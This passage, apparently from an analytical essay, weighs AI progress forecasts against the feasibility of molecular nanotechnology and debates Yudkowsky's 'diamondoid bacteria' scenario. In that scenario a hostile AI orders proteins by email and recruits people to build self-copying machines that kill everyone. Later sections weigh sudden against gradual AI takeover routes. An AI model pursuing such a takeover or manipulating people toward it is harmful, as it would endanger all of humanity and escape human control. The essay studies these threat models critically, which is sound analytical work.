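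Forecasters reacted within days. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration, and Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, used this to calculate that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had previously given even odds that AI would replace a company's human researchers before 2029. All of them now expected this in 2027, if nobody deliberately slowed development. They were right to respond to new data, but they moved their dates by a year or more because of an estimate that had a wide range and whose evidence was mostly hidden. Google's finding, from a lab of similar ambition, is a reason to move them less.

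### What could stall the loop

Money is likely to limit the present growth first. Anthropic's spending on computation has been growing about fourfold a year and has reached an annual rate of nearly $40 billion. Three more years at that pace would bring it to about $2.5 trillion, roughly twelve times what Google is spending on infrastructure in 2026. Revenue would have to grow almost as fast, or investors would have to accept much larger losses, so spending growth will probably slow within a few years even if the models keep improving.

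Chips and electricity also take time to supply. Epoch AI reports that demand for AI chips still exceeds supply, and estimates that the world's AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. A few developers can grow faster by taking a larger share of the chips, but the whole industry can't. The largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 946 megawatts of computing equipment by Epoch AI's estimate, close to the output of a large nuclear reactor. A site ten times as large would need new power stations and transmission lines, which usually take years to build.

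Developers could also run short of useful training data. They can generate almost unlimited programming practice problems because a computer can check the answers. But a model learning to choose a research direction may not get a clear result for months, and people may disagree about whether the choice was good. Progress on such tasks could stay slow even if chips are plentiful.

Governments or companies could also deliberately slow development. OpenAI has said that it does not necessarily want rapid self-improvement, and that the decision should depend on human control and democratic choice. Lifland and colleagues assume no such slowdown in their date forecasts.

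Most of these obstacles would slow the loop without stopping it, because better algorithms could keep improving the models for a while. If research became the main bottleneck, AI could also help with part of it. Physical work is a harder case. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* predicts that physical work in science will have advanced proportionally less than digital work by 2030.

### What a forecaster can do with a measured trend

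AI forecasters can make predictions that could soon be proven wrong. If METR's time horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it should reach about 270 hours by November 2027. If it returns to the older doubling time of seven months, it should reach about 90 hours. This threefold difference is larger than the 2.3-fold error that ErnestScribbler considered. One year of results should therefore show which prediction is closer, provided METR can build tasks that long.

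The forecaster can also watch the causes of the trend. If developers buy fewer chips or costs fall more slowly, the forecaster has reason to predict a later date before the benchmark results change. Assembler forecasters had no measured trend to check or adjust in these ways.

But forecasters still have to decide how long a horizon would be enough for transformative AI, which METR's data cannot show. At the current pace, models would reach a month of full-time work in about ten months and ten years of it in nearly three years. Someone who thinks a month is enough will therefore give a date about two years earlier than someone who requires a decade, even if they agree about every measurement. The 33-fold gap between benchmarks and office work could add another year and a half to either forecast, or much more if it keeps widening. Forecasters also have to judge whether models will learn to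 do work that nobody can score easily, and they have only about a year of data on that.

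## Forecasts that combine advanced AI with molecular nanotechnology

In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler expected AI and assemblers to speed each other up. In most recent forecasts, AI comes first and then invents nanotechnology. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra's view that superhuman AI agents will probably develop "truly sci-fi technologies like near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology" a year or two after they take over research. Anyone who accepts this forecast is also making a forecast about assemblers, so they need some idea of how hard assemblers are to build.

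### The "diamondoid bacteria" scenario

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who in 1999 expected nanotechnology by 2010, described the best-known forecast of this kind in a 2022 essay. In it, a hostile AI emails DNA sequences to companies that make proteins to order, then pays or persuades someone to mix the products. The proteins assemble themselves into a simple nanofactory, which builds better machinery, which builds "diamondoid bacteria". These run on sunlight, copy themselves using elements from the air, spread through the atmosphere into people's blood, and kill everyone at a set time. Yudkowsky called this a lower bound, because a real superintelligence might think of something better. The first steps follow Drexler's 1981 plan to start with proteins and move on to stiffer machines, with an AI doing the work of generations of biochemists.

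The computational physicist who judged mechanosynthesis "fairly dead" in 2023 had looked into the field because of this scenario. He found no scientific paper that used the phrase "diamondoid bacteria". The earliest use he could find online was in a September 2021 post by Yudkowsky. He thought inventing the term was a mistake because it sounds like established science, and readers who look it up and find nothing will distrust the rest of the argument.

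His main objections were about chemistry and laboratory work. Freitas and Merkle's own calculations showed that two of their carbon-carrying tools would fuse if they met end to end, and that a tool could also ruin itself by pulling hydrogen off its neighbour. A factory would have to keep enormous numbers of these tools close together without ever letting them touch. A free-living machine would also have to collect its own carbon, power itself and move around.

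He expected AI to speed this work up only somewhat over the next decade, assuming no sudden explosion in AI capabilities. Machine learning could shorten some quantum calculations and help operators restore damaged microscope tips. But good simulations could still take days or weeks on a supercomputer, and people would still have to order parts, prepare samples and work out why experiments failed. A hostile AI that used human laboratories would therefore have to work at human speed. To replace them, it would first need people to build it an automated laboratory, which would probably take years. He concluded that nanotechnology would be a poor plan for such an AI, and that people would have a very good chance of noticing the attempt.

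Yudkowsky replied that he now mostly said "covalently bonded" bacteria, because "diamondoid" made people worry that nobody knew how to build diamond mechanically. The physicist answered that ordinary bacteria are full of covalent bonds, so the new phrase doesn't distinguish the machines from living cells. Yudkowsky presumably meant machines that use strong bonds where cells rely on weak attractions. But another commenter pointed out that Drexler wanted stiff parts so that every step would be predictable. Machines made of something softer than diamond would behave more like cells, with molecules drifting into place, steps that sometimes fail, and a constant need for repair. Drexler's calculations in *Nanosystems* are much less informative about such machines.

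### What a million superintelligences could do

One commenter accepted most of the physicist's account but thought he had answered the wrong question. The commenter agreed that human scientists would probably not build a nanofactory within our lifetimes, but said a million superintelligences might do it in a few years. The two then gave probability estimates, which both described as guesses.

| Question | Commenter | Physicist |
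|---|---|---|
| Is a nanofactory made of diamond-like material possible in principle? | About 80% | 0 to 10% |
| Could something self-copying and more impressive than existing microbes be made from any material? | About 95%, if it must also be far more programmable than life | Above 95%, but perhaps not much more impressive |
| Could a million superintelligences build something like a nanofactory in a few years? | About 50%, and 5% for a diamond-like one | Probably not |
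| What would hold them back? | Experimental data or computing power | Experiments |

The physicist and the commenter disagreed mainly about how many experiments the work would need and how quickly AIs could run them. Neither expected a shortage of clever ideas. The commenter imagined a cooperative nation whose people would do physical work for the AIs, and thought the AIs might have a specialised automated laboratory within a year or two. The physicist thought just building the equipment could easily take more than a year. He also doubted that a million superintelligences would exist in his lifetime or would cooperate if they did, while the commenter thought many would probably exist by 2030.

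The commenter suggested a way to turn this uncertainty into a number. Suppose that each tenfold increase in research effort has a 5 percent chance of being enough, if the earlier increases were not. After n tenfold increases, the chance of success is

P = 1 − 0.95ⁿ

Suppose also that the AIs could do a million times as much thinking about nanotechnology as people have done, but only a hundred times as many experiments. The chance is then 26 percent if thinking limits the work (n = 6) and about 10 percent if experiments do (n = 2). Neither figure is close to the commenter's 50 percent, which would require 13 or 14 tenfold increases. But the 5 percent per tenfold increase was only meant to illustrate the method, and 11 percent would give a 50 percent chance after six increases.

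The commenter also argued that the physicist's reasoning would have failed badly in the past. In 1600, when the world economy took about 600 years to double, a careful person extrapolating from recent progress might have expected flying machines to take thousands of years. The physicist answered that "at least 100 years" would have been correct in 1600, and that for every idea that changed the world, a hundred others proved unworkable or too expensive. The commenter's example is a good reason not to assume that research will continue at its present speed, but it isn't evidence that the nanofactory will prove workable and affordable.

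The Ottawa company's later experiments give each of them some support. An AI starting today would already have a tool that places carbon on silicon, which nobody had published as of 2023. But the company's researchers could not confidently predict from simulations which of two nearly equal bonds would break, and had to find out in the laboratory. Better theory might have answered that question in advance. A factory would raise many more such questions, and any errors in the simulated answers would show up only in experiments.

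### Two earlier assessments

A few people tried to assess the risks of nanotechnology more systematically before the recent jump in AI capabilities. In 2015 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) published a short review, *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing*. Its staff interviewed specialists instead of judging the technical arguments themselves, and found little agreement on whether the technology was feasible, how to develop it, or when it might arrive. Drexler and Chris Phoenix thought that, with substantial investment and agreement on a route, a version powerful enough to change society might be possible within a decade. Philip Moriarty, Richard Jones and the neurotechnologist Adam Marblestone expected it to take longer. More than a decade later no such technology exists, but Drexler and Phoenix's forecast remains untested because its conditions, a large programme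 and an agreed route, were never met.

*Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, a copy of the review on the website of the charity evaluator GiveWell, reports their view that someone watching the field closely would almost certainly see dangerous capabilities coming, unless a government developed them in a secret project like the Manhattan Project. They disagreed about how plausible such a project was. The Ottawa company has since shown that a private laboratory can work for years without publishing, although its results are nowhere near dangerous. The amount of warning also depends on how fast research moves. If AI compressed thirty years of work into three, a close observer could still see the technology coming but would have much less time to respond.

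In 2022 a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities put numbers on the question. He considered any nanoscale machinery that could roughly match a modest version of Drexler's factory. It had to make a wide range of high-performance products for no more than $1,000 a kilogram, and produce its own weight in goods within three days. He gave a 20 to 70 percent chance that this was feasible at all, and a median date of 2110 if it was. Without transformative AI, he thought the technology had a 1 to 2 percent chance of arriving by 2040. He calculated the chance that it would arrive by then with the help of transformative AI as

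0.16 × 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.032

The first number is his probability of transformative AI by 2040, the second is the probability that the technology is feasible, and the third is the probability that someone then develops it before 2040. Adding the two cases gave him 4 to 5 percent, a figure he called "very made up". But he knew the field well. He named the Canadian Bank Note project as one of the main efforts a year before the physicist found the field nearly dead, and he thought unexpectedly fast progress with scanning probes was perhaps the most likely way for nanotechnology to arrive early.

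A critic with detailed knowledge of nanoscale physics considered even 1 to 2 percent far too high, and put the chance without transformative AI below one in 10,000. The critic argued that no existing programme led to molecular nanotechnology, and that even a huge new one would have to invent the chemistry, the components and the power supply within about three generations of graduate students. The researcher answered that people should rarely be 99.99 percent sure of anything, because in extreme cases they discover they have relied on assumptions they never noticed.

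They disagreed by a factor of at least a hundred about the probability in a world without transformative AI, but accepting the critic's estimate lowers the combined forecast only from 4 or 5 percent to about 3 percent. Most of the remaining probability comes from worlds in which AI does much of the work.

### Multiplying out a compound forecast

A forecast like the 2022 one can rise sharply without any news about nanotechnology. Suppose a forecaster raises the chance of transformative AI by 2040 from 16 to 60 percent because of AI progress since then, and keeps the researcher's other two numbers. The result rises from 3 to 12 percent.

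It helps to separate the question of whether anyone makes a serious attempt from the question of whether the attempt succeeds in time. The numbers below are invented, except that the range for feasibility is the 2022 researcher's. Each probability assumes that the rows above it have come true. Multiplying the central guesses gives

0.60 × 0.50 × 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.048

or about a 5 percent chance of a nanofactory by 2040 with the help of transformative AI. The last column shows how far the answer moves when one factor varies across its range and the others stay at their central values.

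| Factor | Central guess | Range | Chance of a nanofactory by 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI arrives by 2035 | 60% | 30 to 90% | 2.4 to 7.2% |
| A nanofactory is feasible | 50% | 20 to 70% | 1.9 to 6.7% |
| Somebody makes a serious attempt | 80% | 50 to 100% | 3.0 to 6.0% |
| The attempt succeeds by 2040 | 20% | 1 to 80% | 0.2 to 19% |

Varying the last factor across its range changes the forecast 80-fold, while varying any of the others changes it only 2- to 3.5-fold. The last factor's range is so wide because informed people disagree so much about it. Someone who shares Cotra's expectation of a year or two would choose a number near the top, and someone who agrees with the physicist would choose one near the bottom.

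The last factor also depends on when transformative AI arrives. If it arrives in 2028, the AIs have twelve years to develop molecular nanotechnology by 2040, but if it arrives in 2035, they have only five. A forecaster who moves the AI date earlier should therefore raise the last factor as well as the first. How much to raise the last factor depends on whether AI can speed up laboratory work as well as design.

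### Whether AI is removing the obstacles

Drexler (2024) argued in *AI has unblocked progress toward advanced nanotechnology* that AI had already cleared the start of the route to nanotechnology he proposed in 1981, which relied on designed proteins. Designing them turned out to be possible but very difficult, and by his account progress was disappointing for forty years. He wrote that the obstacle had "melted away" with the arrival of AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence, and generative models that propose new proteins.

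Drexler wrote that the chain of developments leading to a nanofactory "remains long", because engineers would have to build systems of proteins and then several further generations of materials and devices. He expected design to be the bottleneck again and AI to determine how fast the work went. He was more hopeful than the physicist, who thought experiments would set the pace even if AI did the designing.

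In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* described general-purpose models that designed proteins by reasoning and writing code. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) gives the laboratory results in *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本*. GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins meant to attach to five targets, and specialised models then supplied amino acid sequences and chose which candidates to test. Of 322 designs tested, 35 (10.9 percent) bound their targets, with at least one success for every target. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised protein-design model, had reported a 19 percent success rate. The models did much better at redesigning existing proteins: when they rewrote the binding loops of six small antibodies, 128 of 182 new versions attached to their targets.

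A success rate of 11 percent is useful if a laboratory can test each part separately. Suppose a molecular machine needs ten new proteins, and each design independently has a 10.9 percent chance of working. If a laboratory tests 30 designs for each protein, it has about a 97 percent chance of finding a working design for any given protein, and about a 73 percent chance of finding one for all ten. If it can test only complete machines, a machine made from ten untested designs has about a one in four billion chance of working. Designers therefore depend heavily on laboratories, at least until their success rate is much higher.

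Drexler's first machines would also have to do more than attach to a target. They would have to pick up a molecule, carry it to the right place and release it, and a protein that binds very tightly may be bad at releasing. The experiments tested binding, so they are good evidence that AI can help with the first stage of the protein route. They provide little evidence about the later stages, including the step from soft machines to stiff ones, which Jones could not see how anyone would take.

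OpenAI's newest internal model produced acceptable designs 43.7 percent of the time on a computer test of protein structures, compared with 27.8 percent for RFdiffusion. But when OpenAI described an earlier protein model, it cautioned that such computer tests "are often of limited value" because better scores may not make the proteins more useful.

Laboratory work is slowing AI's contribution to other sciences too. Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (2025) reported that AI had been slower to bring major gains to biology than to mathematics or physics, because biologists depend on physical experiments.

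If AI makes hypotheses easier to produce but no easier to test, testing becomes the bottleneck. Scientists with more ideas could test the best ones first, so each experiment might be more useful, but it would take as long as before. Suppose physical work took 70 percent of the nine years that the Ottawa company needed to place carbon. Even if AI had done everything else instantly, the company would have needed more than six years. To save much more time, AI would have to reduce the number of experiments, run many at once or build faster instruments.

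*Drexler's Nanotech Software*, written after the launch of Drexler's free design program, points out that venture capitalists would want at least an outline of how to reach commercial nanotechnology in the early 2030s. Evidence that AI will eventually build it would not be enough for them. The writer also worried that publishing such an outline might bring the technology before people were ready for it.

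### Estimating one technology at a time

Epoch AI argues that forecasters have studied how capable AI may become much more carefully than how hard particular inventions would be. It proposes that a few researchers choose one technology, such as a nanofactory, and define exactly what it must do. They would then state their assumptions about the AIs, including how many there are, how fast they work and what machines they can control. Finally, they would estimate the time or resources those AIs would need. Epoch AI knew of only one public study of this kind, in which Damon Binder designed a simple solar power system and found that an economy with abundant robot labour could double the system in weeks.

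The Ottawa results allow a rough estimate of the time and equipment cost for one part of a nanofactory, the four-million-atom arm in *Nanosystems*. Suppose AIs do all the thinking instantly and control 1,000 microscopes, each making one placement an hour. To show a tool is reliable enough, they would need more than eight million successful placements in a row, which would take nearly a year. Building the arm's parts would take another 83 days. If the microscopes cost $2 million each, the total would be $2 billion, less than Anthropic was spending on computing each month in the third quarter of 2026.

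So money would not be the main obstacle. But this estimate leaves out the time needed to make the microscopes, find the other reactions, join the parts and cut the error rate by a factor of about 200,000. Most of Cotra's year or two would pass before the AIs had a single arm. Instruments a hundred times faster, however, would reduce the testing and building to less than five days. Anyone defending her forecast should explain how AIs would get such instruments quickly.

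Epoch AI responds to the objection that engineering studies of distant technologies never work. It points out that Konstantin Tsiolkovsky showed in 1903 how rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before one reached space, and that Arthur C. Clarke proposed communications satellites about 19 years early. It admits that it picked successful examples. These examples also show a limit of the method, since nobody in 1903 could have used Tsiolkovsky's equation to tell whether to expect a rocket in ten years or a hundred. Adding assumptions about the size and speed of the workforce is meant to make such studies more useful for predicting when a technology will arrive.

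Others object that nobody can predict what a superintelligence would do. Epoch AI suggests first considering what a billion AIs could do if each matched the best human experts. If they could build nanotechnology in a few years, smarter AIs surely could too. If they couldn't, the result would be less conclusive, but it would show which further abilities AIs would need, and people could then debate those.

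### How much the case for AI risk depends on nanotechnology

Yudkowsky's argument doesn't strictly require nanotechnology. He claims that something far more capable than people would find some way to defeat them, and the bacteria are one illustration. The commenter who debated the physicist took a similar view, adding that if nanotechnology took ten years or more, the AIs would probably have better ways of taking over. In the revised version of his article, *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, Drexler told readers that they could largely set nanotechnology aside for now, because AI-driven advances in robotics, production and research would have broadly similar effects. "AI is pivotal; physical technologies are secondary," he wrote. Drexler has spent his career on nanotechnology and has reason to stress its importance, so this judgement deserves some weight.

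Yet nanotechnology would be hard to replace in Yudkowsky's scenario, because it lets an AI act quickly and in secret and could also let the AI survive afterwards. An AI that killed everyone by some other means would still need power stations, chip factories and robots to maintain them. It would have to wait until the world had built enough robots, which would probably take years and be hard to hide. If nanotechnology is very difficult, a sudden takeover by an AI with few physical resources becomes less likely, but the likelihood of a slower takeover, in which people gradually hand over factories, armies and governments to AI systems, hardly changes.

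The physicist also pointed out that if AIs can invent nanotechnology only after taking control, it has no bearing on whether they can take control. The commenter had not assumed that nanotechnology would come first, so on this point the two were answering different questions.

How much someone's estimate of the risk should change depends on what they think of the other routes. Suppose a hostile superintelligence has a 5 percent chance of being able to use nanotechnology against people, and an independent 30 percent chance of having some other way to defeat them. The chance that it has at least one is

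1 − 0.95 × 0.70 = 0.335

If nanotechnology has a 5 percent chance of producing an outcome, and the other routes have an independent 30 percent chance in total, the outcome has a 33.5 percent chance. Ruling out nanotechnology lowers that only to 30 percent. But if the other routes have a 1 percent chance in total, ruling out nanotechnology lowers the outcome's chance from about 6 percent to 1 percent.

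Critics sometimes skip this step. Émile Torres, a prominent opponent of the movement in which many of these debates take place, dismissed AI risk altogether by citing "diamondoid bacteria", an idea Torres called "patently ridiculous". Even if Torres is right about the bacteria, the other routes remain. People who worry about AI can make the opposite mistake by leaving their forecasts unchanged. Someone who expected a sudden takeover mainly because nanotechnology seemed easy for a superintelligence should consider one less likely after learning how slow the laboratory work has been, unless they have separate reasons to think another route would be just as fast.
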